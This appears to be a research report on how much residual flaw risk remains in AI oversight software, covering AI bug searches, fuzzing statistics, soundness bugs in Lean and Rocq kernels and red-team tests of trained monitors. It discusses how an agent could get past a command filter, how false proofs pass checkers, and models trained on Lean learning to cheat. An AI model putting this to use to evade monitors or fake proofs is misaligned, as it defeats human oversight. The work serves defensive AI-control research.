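Improvements of that kind greatly increased the number of flaws found in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes work by Yan Shoshitaishvili and students at Arizona State University. With older GPT models, they found around 300 flaws, compared with 479 reported for Mythos. A better workflow raised their total to around 600, and training the models on the properties of known flaws raised it to about 1,000. The team found flaws faster than it could report them, so maintainers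 can't have confirmed them all, but the kernel clearly still had flaws that a better search could find.

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, found that Claude Opus 4.8 missed one bug in repeated trials but caught it when given a precise mathematical specification of the function and asked for a counterexample. When a search stops finding flaws, the software may still contain some that a different method would detect.

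Chrome has the longest series of counts since the surge began. The counts fell from 429 fixes in June to 213 in November, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) and earlier release notes, but the drop may partly reflect a change in the release schedule. Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes* announced that, starting with version 153, the company would release a new version every two weeks instead of every four.

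| Chrome release, 2026 | Security fixes | Weeks in cycle | Fixes per week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149, June | 429 | 4 | 107 | Google |
| Late July | 370 | 4 | 93 | SecurityWeek |
| 152, August | 327 | 4 | 82 | Google |
| 153, September | 230 | 2 | 115 | Google |
| 155, October | 247 | 2 | 124 | Google |
| 157, November | 213 | 2 | 107 | Google |

Fixes per week were the same in November as in June. The table leaves out smaller updates between the main releases, such as one in September with 108 fixes. Google itself had found more than 40 of those 108 flaws before July, so fixes can lag discoveries by months. The rate of discovery could therefore have been falling since the summer without yet lowering the rate of fixes.

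There are still good reasons to expect a decline eventually. Google's AI tools also check new code every day, and in May they stopped just over 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. If new flaws enter Chrome at roughly that rate, most of the hundreds that Google fixes each month must come from a backlog of older flaws. In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) proposes testing for a decline in curl by checking whether the age of newly found vulnerabilities falls towards zero, as it should when the old ones run out. By October he was telling audiences that new finds tended to be less serious and would probably become less frequent. But curl's October release came early because someone had reported a rather significant flaw.

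The evidence up to November fits the view that any one search method can find only a limited number of flaws, and that each better method can find more. A monitor's developers need to know how many flaws remain after their own AI search. The Mythos scan of curl found one vulnerability, and people confirmed about 28 more from late May to October. Some of those may be in newer code, and the other searchers together put in far more effort, but the scan evidently missed many flaws.

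If a search catches 10% of the flaws in the 50,000-line monitor and the developers fix them, the chance that at least one flaw remains falls from 81% to 77%, assuming the flaw density of OpenBSD 2.4. Ten such searches would lower it to 44% if each missed flaws independently of the others, though at curl's density an expected 5.8 flaws would still remain. Ten runs of the same model would do less because they would miss many of the same flaws. The agent under oversight may also be a newer model that can find flaws those runs missed.

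## Fuzzing and the risk left after it

A fuzzer generates its inputs at random and counts them, so it's possible to estimate how much of the program's behaviour is still unseen. An AI search that finds nothing gives no direct measure of what it missed.

A typical fuzzer starts from a few valid inputs, called seeds, which for a command filter might be ordinary commands. The fuzzer picks a seed, changes it in random places and runs the program on the result, often thousands of times a second. Code added to the program records which parts of the program each input runs. A tool such as AddressSanitizer adds further code that makes the program crash when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't, since many such mistakes would otherwise go unnoticed.

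A fuzzer finds only the kinds of failure it is set up to detect. A filter doesn't crash when it lets a forbidden command through, so fuzzing won't reveal the mistake unless somebody writes a check that detects wrong verdicts.

Fuzzers also differ in whether they learn, as *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) explains. A blackbox fuzzer uses the same seeds throughout. A greybox fuzzer adds any input that reaches new code to its seeds, so it gets further into the program over time. Greybox fuzzers are the most popular kind, but their learning makes the statistics much harder.

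### Behaviours as species

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing like the problem ecologists face when they estimate how many insect species their traps have missed. Each generated input corresponds to a trapped insect, and its species is what the program does with it, for example the path it takes through the code and whether it crashes. Nearly all the information about undiscovered behaviours comes from those seen rarely, rather than those seen thousands of times.

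The estimate that Böhme borrows is due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German Enigma ciphers. Take n inputs and set one of them aside. It shows something that none of the others show only if its behaviour occurred exactly once. If f₁ behaviours occurred exactly once, this is true of f₁ of the n inputs, so

chance that the next input shows something new ≈ f₁ / n

To derive this more carefully, let pᵢ be the chance that a generated input shows behaviour i. The chance that nobody has seen this behaviour after n inputs is (1 − pᵢ)^n, so the expected chance of something new on the next input is

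Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

The chance that behaviour i has occurred exactly once is n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding these up over all behaviours gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n gives

E(f₁) / n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − pᵢ in each term, which is almost 1 for a rare behaviour. Because the factor is slightly less than 1, the Good-Turing estimate is slightly too high on average.

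If 20 behaviours each occurred exactly once in 100 million inputs, the estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is 20/100,000,000, or 1 in 5 million. The fuzzer should then need about 5 million more inputs to find one.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the formula on simulated Enigma messages. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had occurred exactly once, which gives an estimated 40.1% chance that the next message uses a new key. Of another 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not occurred in the first 2,000.

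Böhme's main example is a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, with AFL. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had been taken exactly once, and the chance was about 8 in 10 million. New paths had become about ten times harder to find. AFL's own display would suggest the opposite, because it shows only the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second.

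A related formula estimates how many behaviours are still unseen. If f₁ behaviours have occurred exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the number unseen is about f₁²/(2f₂). At 24 hours f₂ was 42, which gives an estimate of about 107 unseen paths, but AFL found roughly 300 more over the next six days. The formula tends to give a minimum, and its derivation doesn't allow for greybox fuzzers such as AFL. AFL found no crashes during the week.

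### What the estimate bounds

Residual risk is the probability that the next generated input reveals a bug not yet found. Böhme argues that the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of new behaviour is an upper bound on this risk. If no input has caused a crash so far, any crash would be a new behaviour. The chance of a crash on the next input therefore can't exceed the chance of a new behaviour, and most new behaviours will be harmless.

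If a fuzzer sees 20 behaviours only once each in 100 million inputs, the Good-Turing bound on the crash rate is 2 in 10 million. If the inputs are independent and none causes a crash, the rule of three gives a tighter upper bound of 3 in 100 million at 95% confidence. Good-Turing is more useful for estimating how much behaviour the fuzzer has yet to see, including behaviour that no crash detector would flag.

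If an agent's commands came from the same distribution as the fuzzer's inputs, the bound would imply that a thousand commands have at most about a 0.02% chance of hitting an unseen bug.

But the bound is not the chance that a flaw exists. Suppose a command filter fails only on commands that contain one particular eight-byte sequence. A generator that picks eight bytes at random will produce the sequence about once in 1.8 × 10^19 tries, so 100 million inputs have about a 1 in 180 billion chance of including it. Fuzzing would therefore give the same record and the same bound for this filter as for a flawless one. Yet an agent that had read the filter's code could trigger the flaw on its first attempt.

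Residual risk is therefore a measure of the third factor in the chain, the chance of finding a flaw, and it applies only to an adversary that searches the way the fuzzer does. Estimating the chance that a flaw exists also requires knowing how likely the fuzzer was to find one if it was there. The count of rare behaviours isn't enough to determine that, because the flaw may be far rarer than any behaviour the fuzzer has triggered.

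### Fuzzers that learn

The Good-Turing derivation assumes that each pᵢ stays the same throughout the run. Suppose a flaw needs four particular bytes and the program checks them one at a time. A blackbox fuzzer that guesses all four at random has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance with each input. A greybox fuzzer that gets the first byte right reaches new code, so it keeps that input and builds on it. Once it has a seed with three correct bytes, it has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing the last one. Most of its recorded inputs date from when the flaw was much harder to reach, so they are a poor guide to the chance that the next input will trigger it.

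Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing, the most popular kind. The supposed upper bound can therefore be well below the true value, and an engineer who stops when the estimate falls below the acceptable level might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level.

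This differed from the original results. Böhme had tested the estimators on six programs with AFL, found them reasonably accurate even though AFL learns as it runs, and expected the bias to shrink as discoveries slowed. Liyanage confirmed mathematically that the bias shrinks over time, but reported that the estimates were still much too low in experiments with LibFuzzer, another greybox fuzzer.

The 2021 paper proposed estimators to correct the bias. The Reset estimator counts only behaviours that have occurred once since a recent change to the seeds. The Mean Local estimator makes a separate estimate for each seed and averages them, giving more weight to seeds that the fuzzer picks more often. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested both on eight programs in 24-hour greybox runs. Reset's estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and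 by about 2,600 on a typical one. Mean Local's estimates were typically about 70 times too high. Its average error for the database program SQLite was 4.6, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

Lee and Böhme's version of Mean Local was still typically about 33 times too high. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate because it wastes computing time instead of giving false confidence. But none of the three estimators comes close to measuring the risk left after greybox fuzzing.

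### Overestimates in blackbox fuzzing

Blackbox fuzzing keeps the probabilities fixed, as Good-Turing assumes, but the estimate can still be far too high. Fuzzers usually record which blocks of code an input runs, and one input can run hundreds of blocks for the first time. If each block is counted as a separate species, f₁/n estimates the expected number of new blocks per input, which can be much larger than the chance that an input runs at least one new block.

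In an example by Lee and Böhme, only four blocks have run exactly once after 99 inputs. The hundredth input enters a rarely used part of the program and runs about a thousand new blocks in a row. The number of blocks seen once jumps to 1,021, and dividing by 100 inputs gives an estimated "probability" of 10.21. Their correction instead counts the inputs that ran at least one block no other input ran. Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 3%.

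The correction was tested on eight programs, using a version of AFL with its learning switched off. Each 24-hour run was followed by another 24 hours of fuzzing, and each estimate was compared with the share of later inputs that reached new code. Good-Turing's average error was larger than the true value for seven of the eight programs, and about 16 times the true value for the worst. The corrected estimate's error was smaller than the true value for five programs, and 4.7 times the true value for the worst.

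The difference matters most for deciding when to stop fuzzing. In SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The corrected estimate fell below that level after 7.2 minutes, but the Good-Turing estimate took almost six hours.

For actual bugs, even the corrected estimate is a long way off. Lee and Böhme fuzzed four programs in which a blackbox fuzzer can find bugs within a day, and compared the estimates with the measured chance of hitting a bug not yet found:

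| Program | Bug-triggering inputs per million at the start | Good-Turing error, as a multiple of the true risk | Corrected error, as a multiple of the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assimp (3D models) | 38 | 1,091 | 53 |
| File (file types) | 31 | 124 | 39 |
| Harfbuzz (text layout) | 19 | 3,557 | 348 |
| Libxml2 (XML files) | 6.7 | 1,190 | 108 |

Lee and Böhme describe the improvement as one to two orders of magnitude, but in these figures it is 3-fold to 20-fold. Most of the remaining error is probably unavoidable with this approach. The correction gives a better estimate of the chance of reaching new code, but most new code doesn't contain a bug, and counting code blocks can't identify which new code does.

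A residual-risk figure from a well-run blackbox fuzzing campaign is a reasonable upper bound on the true risk but a poor estimate of it. If a developer reports a bound of 1 in a million for a monitor, the true risk per generated input could easily be a hundred times lower.

### The cost of the next discovery

The simplest response to a high residual risk is to keep fuzzing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much this helps, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines. But the number of machines needed to find additional bugs in the same time grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs.

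With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to crash 166 test runs fell from almost six hours to under a minute. Finding new vulnerabilities took many more machines. On 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of additional vulnerabilities found.

Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines by rescaling the times from long runs on one machine, so that six hours on one machine stood for 45 minutes on eight. This ignores the work of coordinating the machines, which would add to the computing needed for each new discovery.

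The species model offers an explanation. After n inputs, the expected number of behaviours found is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

If each input has probability p of triggering a flaw, a fuzzer will probably have found the flaw once it has run more than 1/p inputs. Suppose a program has two flaws that about one input in a thousand triggers, two that about one in ten thousand triggers, two that about one in a hundred thousand triggers, and so on. Each tenfold increase in inputs then finds about two more flaws. The number found grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, much like the curve fitted to OpenBSD, and we can't tell from it where the series of flaws ends.

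This helps a defender whose adversary uses the same fuzzer. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new in a month of fuzzing on 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. An attacker with 250 million machines would find at most about five more in a month. For an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, Böhme and Falk put the chance of finding a new bug at about 15% or less. That looks too low by their own law, because five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines is 0.75 per doubling, which gives a 53% chance of finding at least one in the Poisson model.

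The straight line also fits some programs better than others. For three of six programs fuzzed with AFL, the gains in new seeds were even smaller than the law predicts. But in libxml2, one measure of code coverage suddenly began to grow faster. When Böhme and Falk extended the runs to three months, they found two phases of growth, each close to a straight line but with different slopes, so a forecast from the first phase alone would have been wrong.

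The largest test of long-term fuzzing is OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for open-source projects. In 2018 Böhme put its output at about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. Böhme and Falk reported that by 2020 Google was fuzzing its own and others' software on more than 25,000 machines, and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. These totals don't separate bugs found in the first weeks from those found after years, or bugs in old code from those in new code.

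Some evidence suggests that OSS-Fuzz had exhausted what its fuzzers could easily reach. When Böhme and Falk ran LibFuzzer with the projects' own seeds, it often stopped discovering new behaviour soon after the start, so they removed the seeds to have something to measure. But software can still contain flaws after a fuzzer stops finding new behaviour in it. Mozilla's AI searches found hundreds more flaws in Firefox after years of fuzzing. The exponential law applies to more searching of the same kind, and an AI system that reads the code searches differently.

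### Sampling users instead of inputs

A fuzzer's inputs are unlike what most people type into a program. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) propose applying the same formula to users. Before releasing a program, its developers let some users try it and record the defects those users encounter. If s defects are each recorded exactly once in n encounters, s/n estimates the chance that the next encounter involves a defect nobody has reported.

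The advantage is that each defect counts in proportion to the number of users it affects. Ten defects in an obscure menu may matter less than one on the sign-in screen. The developers don't need to know how many defects there are, or to describe separately how people use the program, because the users' behaviour determines the weights.

The estimate depends heavily on what n counts. Suppose 10,000 people test a program, 100 of them encounter one defect each, and five defects turn up only once. Dividing five by the 100 encounters gives 5%, the chance that a user who encounters a defect encounters a new one. Dividing five by all 10,000 testers gives 0.05%, the chance that any given user encounters a new defect. The first figure is an upper bound on the second, but a very loose one. In the proposal's own simulations, every draw is an encounter with a defect, so the two counts are equal.

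The bound also holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true value in only 53% of samples. This rose to 57% with 50 encounters and 89% with 100. A developer who treats s/n from a single small sample as a safe limit would be wrong almost half the time. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest adding a margin for sampling error, for which statisticians have general formulas.

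One defect can also hide another. A user whose program crashes at sign-in never reaches a bug on the next screen. The paper argues that this needs no special treatment, because only users who get past the first defect can meet the hidden one. That is right for the current version, but developers usually fix the defects they find. Suppose the program crashes at sign-in for 30% of testers and no defect has turned up only once, so s/n is zero. After the fix, those 30% go on to screens that perhaps no tester has seen, and their chance of meeting a new defect may be high. The paper accepts that each estimate applies only to the current version, so the developers would have to sample again after every important fix.

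So far the evidence comes only from simulated defects. Public bug trackers can't supply real data, because people usually file a defect once however many users it affects, so almost every defect looks rare. The method needs automatic crash reports or similar records of each time a user encounters a defect. A command filter could in principle keep such records, but only if somebody checked enough of its decisions to notice the dangerous commands it had let through.

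The fuzzing bound and the user bound both hold only for the distribution of inputs sampled. Böhme compares a fuzzer to a net that can't trap insects smaller than its mesh. If a fuzzer generates only valid commands of up to 1,000 characters, for example, its bound doesn't cover invalid or longer ones. A sample of an agent's ordinary commands can bound the chance that its next ordinary command triggers an unseen defect in the filter. If the developer replaces the model, or if the agent starts choosing commands to get past the filter, the commands come from a different distribution and the bound no longer applies.

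## Flaws found in proof checkers and verified software

A formal proof applies to every input a program could receive, including those an adversary will choose, whereas testing usually covers only a sample. But another program has to check the proof, and a flaw in that checker can make the proof worthless.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) rely on a small kernel for the final check of a proof. A person or an AI system writes the proof with the help of a large body of untrusted code, which turns it into elementary steps. The kernel checks every step against the rules of the logic and should reject the result if the untrusted code made a mistake. A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a proof checker accept a false statement. Because a contradiction implies every statement, an author who gets one contradiction past the kernel can "prove" anything.

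A proof kernel is more likely to be free of flaws than any other oversight software. It is short, the rules of logic define what it should accept, and specialists have studied it closely, partly by writing rival kernels for the same logic. A command filter usually has none of these advantages. However, one experienced Lean programmer complains that nobody has written down all of Lean's rules, so in places the rules are whatever the kernel accepts.

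### The record for 2026

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for soundness bugs. About 72 hours of computing produced seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq, where people had been finding roughly one soundness bug a year. The search found none in Lean's official kernel. In April, one could reasonably have concluded from these results that Lean's kernel was safer than Rocq's, and perhaps that it had no soundness bugs.

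Between 22 July and 14 September, four Lean releases fixed eight soundness bugs. The last column shows how nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, handled false proofs based on these bugs.

| Lean release | Date | New soundness bugs fixed | Found by | Result in nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | 1 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported |
| 4.32.2 | 28 July | 1 | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | Outdated version accepted the proof |
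| 4.33.0 | 10 August | 3 | Daniel Selsam (OpenAI), with a cybersecurity AI | Rejected all 3 |
| 4.34.0 | 14 September | 3 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Accepted 1, not vulnerable to the other 2 |

The bug behind release 4.32.2 drew the most attention because Kumar chose to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar published the AI-assisted "disproof" on 25 July, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and that the developers had a fix an hour later.

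The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Passing both checkers required two unrelated bugs, one in each. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed in the latest version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. An adversary that reads bug reports can pair a new flaw in one checker with a recently fixed flaw in another, so an outdated second checker gives much less protection than a current one.

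Selsam's first search turned up six more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Lean's (2026) August release notes classify three of the six as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness bug. The other two are not known to affect soundness. According to Lean's (2026) September notes, nanoda had also accepted one of the false proofs in Selsam's next batch.

The eight bugs don't include flaws that leave the kernel sound but mislead the user. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one such flaw, which made a nonsensical proof appear with check marks in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

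Tools other than Lean have such flaws too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build verified checkers for automatic solvers. Security analysts use these solvers to decide, for example, whether a network has any attack path. The project found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers, including z3. A mistake is especially hard to notice when the solver reports that no attack path exists, because an engineer then has no path to examine.

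### What the empty search in March was worth

Lean's kernel almost certainly had flaws while Stérin was searching it. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* contains a false proof that relies on two of the flaws fixed in September, and version 4.28.0 accepts that proof. By 11 April the developers were building version 4.31, so 4.28.0 is probably at least as old as the March search.

Suppose that all eight flaws were there in March and that the search had the same chance d of finding each one, independently of the others. Then

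P(no finds) = (1 − d)^8

If the kernel had eight flaws and the search had a 10% chance (d) of finding each one, it had a 43% chance of finding nothing. Someone who started with even odds between a clean kernel and one with eight flaws should have raised the probability of a clean kernel only to 70%. An empty result would be less than 5% likely only if d were above 31%. Nobody had measured d for this model and kernel. The seven proofs in Rocq were a poor substitute for that measurement because Rocq has a different kernel.

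As in the AI searches of Firefox and curl, later searches found what an earlier one had missed. Newer models were probably part of the reason, but people also searched much harder after Kumar's disproof. Rocq's history of one soundness bug a year was an even worse guide than the search that found nothing. At that rate, seven bugs would have taken about seven years to find, but Claude found seven in three days of computing, if each of the seven proofs used a different bug.

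The flaw density of Lean's kernel is also high for a program with these advantages. One of the eight bugs was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run, and the other seven were in the kernel. At OpenBSD 2.4's density of 0.033 flaws per thousand lines, a program with seven flaws would have about 212,000 lines, and the kernel is far smaller. The difference is partly because a kernel's only job is to reject bad proofs, so a much larger share of its mistakes are security flaws than in an operating system. The AI searches of 2026 were also more intensive than the ones behind the OpenBSD count.

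### How many of the eight an adversary could use

Almost all of these bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they posed little risk to a mathematician checking honest work. The risk is greater when an AI system submits the proof and has a reason to cheat, though it still depends on how the user runs the checker.

In the ordinary set-up, the author's code can run in the same process as the kernel. All eight bugs were potentially usable there, although one needs at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. They hardly mattered, because a malicious author already had more direct ways to cheat, according to Lean's (2026) notes for the first July release.

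For proofs that may be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which keeps the proof author's code away from the process that checks the proof. Two of the five soundness bugs fixed by 10 August could still get a false proof past comparator. Lean's (2026) notes for that release confirm that one of them was the Collatz bug. The September notes describe all three new bugs as relevant to proofs from an untrusted source, which would bring the number that could get past comparator to five of eight. Only one of the eight is known to get a false proof past both comparator and an up-to-date version of nanoda.

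These counts are unusually direct evidence about the second factor in the chain, the chance that an existing flaw is exploitable. The share of the same eight flaws that were exploitable was 100%, about 63% or about 13%, depending on the set-up. The sample is small and includes only flaws that people found, so another batch could give quite different shares.

### Second checkers or smaller kernels

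The Collatz episode set off a dispute about whether a second checker is worth having. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argued on 30 July that it isn't, in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. Independent checking also requires the proof assistant to store every proof in full, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson sees this as a constant burden for a backup that may fail when it is needed.

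Paulson would instead put less into the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in support for features that mathematicians constantly use, such as recursive data types, while proof assistants in the HOL family derive them from a few basic axioms. The derivation is laborious, but a mistake in it can't create a contradiction because the small kernel still checks every step. For users who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle.

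De Moura drew the opposite conclusion from the same event. He argued that independent checking had made cheating harder, because the false disproof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and that users needed only to keep both checkers up to date. Two days after Paulson's post, he could also cite the six mistakes from Selsam's first search, all of which nanoda had caught.

Paulson's claim may still be true if taken literally. Selsam was looking for kernel bugs, and nanoda's rejections confirmed that it didn't share them, but they didn't keep a user from believing a false theorem. Few people had submitted dishonest proofs before 2026, however, so a second checker had few chances to do that. The deliberate tests are better evidence of how one would do against an adversary. A current nanoda would have stopped six of the seven soundness bugs with a known result, though with so few cases,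 the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from under 1% to 58%.

The checkers must also be truly independent. Another Lean kernel, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its author carried over that part of the design from the official kernel. The protection two checkers give together depends on how often they share a flaw, which is a question for reliability theory.

Paulson's diagnosis of the cause holds up well. The Collatz bug and at least one of the August bugs were in the kernel's code for handling nested data types, which a HOL kernel wouldn't contain. A small kernel with a second checker would be better than either remedy alone.

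### Kernels with a consistency proof

In October Lean's developers tried a third remedy, proving that a kernel has no soundness bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel that Claude models wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning an interpretation in which all of it is true. A contradiction has no such model, so con-leche can't accept one if it runs as written. It is also fast, executing 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

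The trusted computing base is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For con-leche, it still includes Lean's compiler and runtime, and the proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. The runtime is a concern because one of the September soundness bugs was there. The same release dropped support for old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because their bugs could make Lean unsound in rare cases.

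To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. To pass both checkers, a false proof would then probably need a flaw in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching one in Rust's. De Moura considers such a match very unlikely, which is reasonable for accidental flaws.

Con-leche's consistency proof also involves a circularity, because the official kernel checked it a few weeks after the kernel's developers had fixed eight soundness bugs. The kernel would probably still catch an honest mistake in the proof, since nearly all the known bugs had to be triggered deliberately. The circularity would matter if the AI models that wrote the proof had been trying to cheat. A reviewer worried about that could recheck the proof with nanoda, which shares little code with the official kernel.

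### A bet on the next false proof

In September two specialists in formal methods bet $256 against each other, a rare explicit forecast. One wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that takes at least 48 hours to discover. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time on the proof. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement.

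The bettor who expects this argues that AI companies will train models heavily on Lean because it can check proofs automatically, and that this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. The other bettor, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks a suspicious expert will quickly see through a false proof, because Lean offers many ways to examine a proof and a trick that gets past one tends to fail another.

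At even stakes, one bettor should put the chance above 50% and the other below it, but the sum is too small to infer much more from. Both believe that Lean contains further flaws, so the bet is about how long people would take to notice a false proof. The optimist also wins in the worst case, where a false proof appears and nobody finds the flaw during the year.

The size of recent proofs makes that case more plausible. De Moura mentions a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with over 13 million lines and another project with more than 50 million. No person will read either in full.

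### What a correct proof leaves open

Even with a perfect kernel, a proof establishes only the statement as written. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with proofs of correctness. They found 16 bugs in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code that connected the systems to the outside world, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

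A fuzzing test in April 2026 showed the same pattern. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression library, and proved much of it correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports that a Claude agent ran the library on 105,823,818 generated inputs over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code. The agent also found a memory flaw in Lean's runtime, present in every version of Lean 4 up to then, and a way to crash the library through its archive reader, which the proofs didn't cover.

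Both the proofs and the language contributed to the clean result for the verified code. One of the library's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. This theorem covers only files that the library itself compressed, but an attacker would supply a file made some other way. Protection against memory errors comes largely from Lean, which rules out many of the mistakes that C programmers make.

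Verification can expose flaws in existing code, as it did in the CPython project. Researchers who used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching, found 11 bugs in its 6,657 lines, or 1.7 per thousand lines. They also found one bug in the formal description of the processor and one in the tool that translated this description into Lean. If these two bugs had gone unnoticed, the proof could have been valid for a processor that behaved differently from the real one.

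### Proving the wrong statement

Mistakes in a specification are harder to catch, because the checker has nothing to compare it with. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software and a verification tool confirmed 49,280 proof obligations. One agent had swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The mistake appeared when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the first packet failed.

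Mathematicians face the same problem when an AI system gives them a finished proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A misstatement that happens to be true, and easier to prove than the intended theorem, is more dangerous. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

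Just reading a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. Xena reports that the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena also reports that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found another kind of mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean proof doesn't follow the written argument OpenAI announced, so checking it in Lean gives no evidence that the written argument works. They also prove that translating ambiguous mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst case over all possible texts and gives no error rate for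 ordinary ones, so their examples are better evidence that such mistakes happen in practice.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that if a logic is consistent, any safety claim it proves is true. Suppose the logic proves that no run of a program ever breaks a certain rule. If that claim were false, some run would break the rule after finitely many steps, and the logic could confirm this by working through them. The logic would then prove both the claim and its opposite, so it would be inconsistent. However, the logic's consistency remains an unproved assumption, and the claim is about a mathematical model of how the program runs. If the real machine does something the model leaves out, the program can break the rule without contradicting the proof.

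For the 50,000-line monitor, a proof therefore lowers the expected number of flaws only in the part it covers. Suppose the developers prove 40,000 lines correct and the other 10,000 have the same flaw density as OpenBSD 2.4. Those 10,000 lines would have 0.33 expected flaws and a 28% chance of at least one, compared with 81% for the whole monitor without proofs. These estimates exclude flaws in the underlying operating system and mistakes in the specification.

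How much the specification adds to the chance of a flaw depends on the kind of oversight software. "No program in the sandbox opens a network connection" is precise enough to prove about a model of the machine. A command filter is supposed to block dangerous commands, but nobody has an exact definition of "dangerous". Its developers could prove that it blocks every command on a list, but an agent could still get past it with a dangerous command that isn't on the list.

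## Red-team tests of AI models used as monitors

Since nobody can define "dangerous" exactly, developers often train a model to recognise dangerous commands from examples. Such a monitor almost certainly lets some dangerous command through, because it must judge a practically unlimited range of inputs. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute states that the institute's testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they tried. For a trained monitor, the first factor in the chain is therefore close to 100%, and the flaw densities matter only for the ordinary code around the model.

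Trained monitors differ in how often they miss attacks, how much searching it takes to find an attack they miss, and whether a trick that works on one input also works on others. A reusable trick is much like an exploit for ordinary code, since the adversary can keep using it until the developers retrain the monitor.

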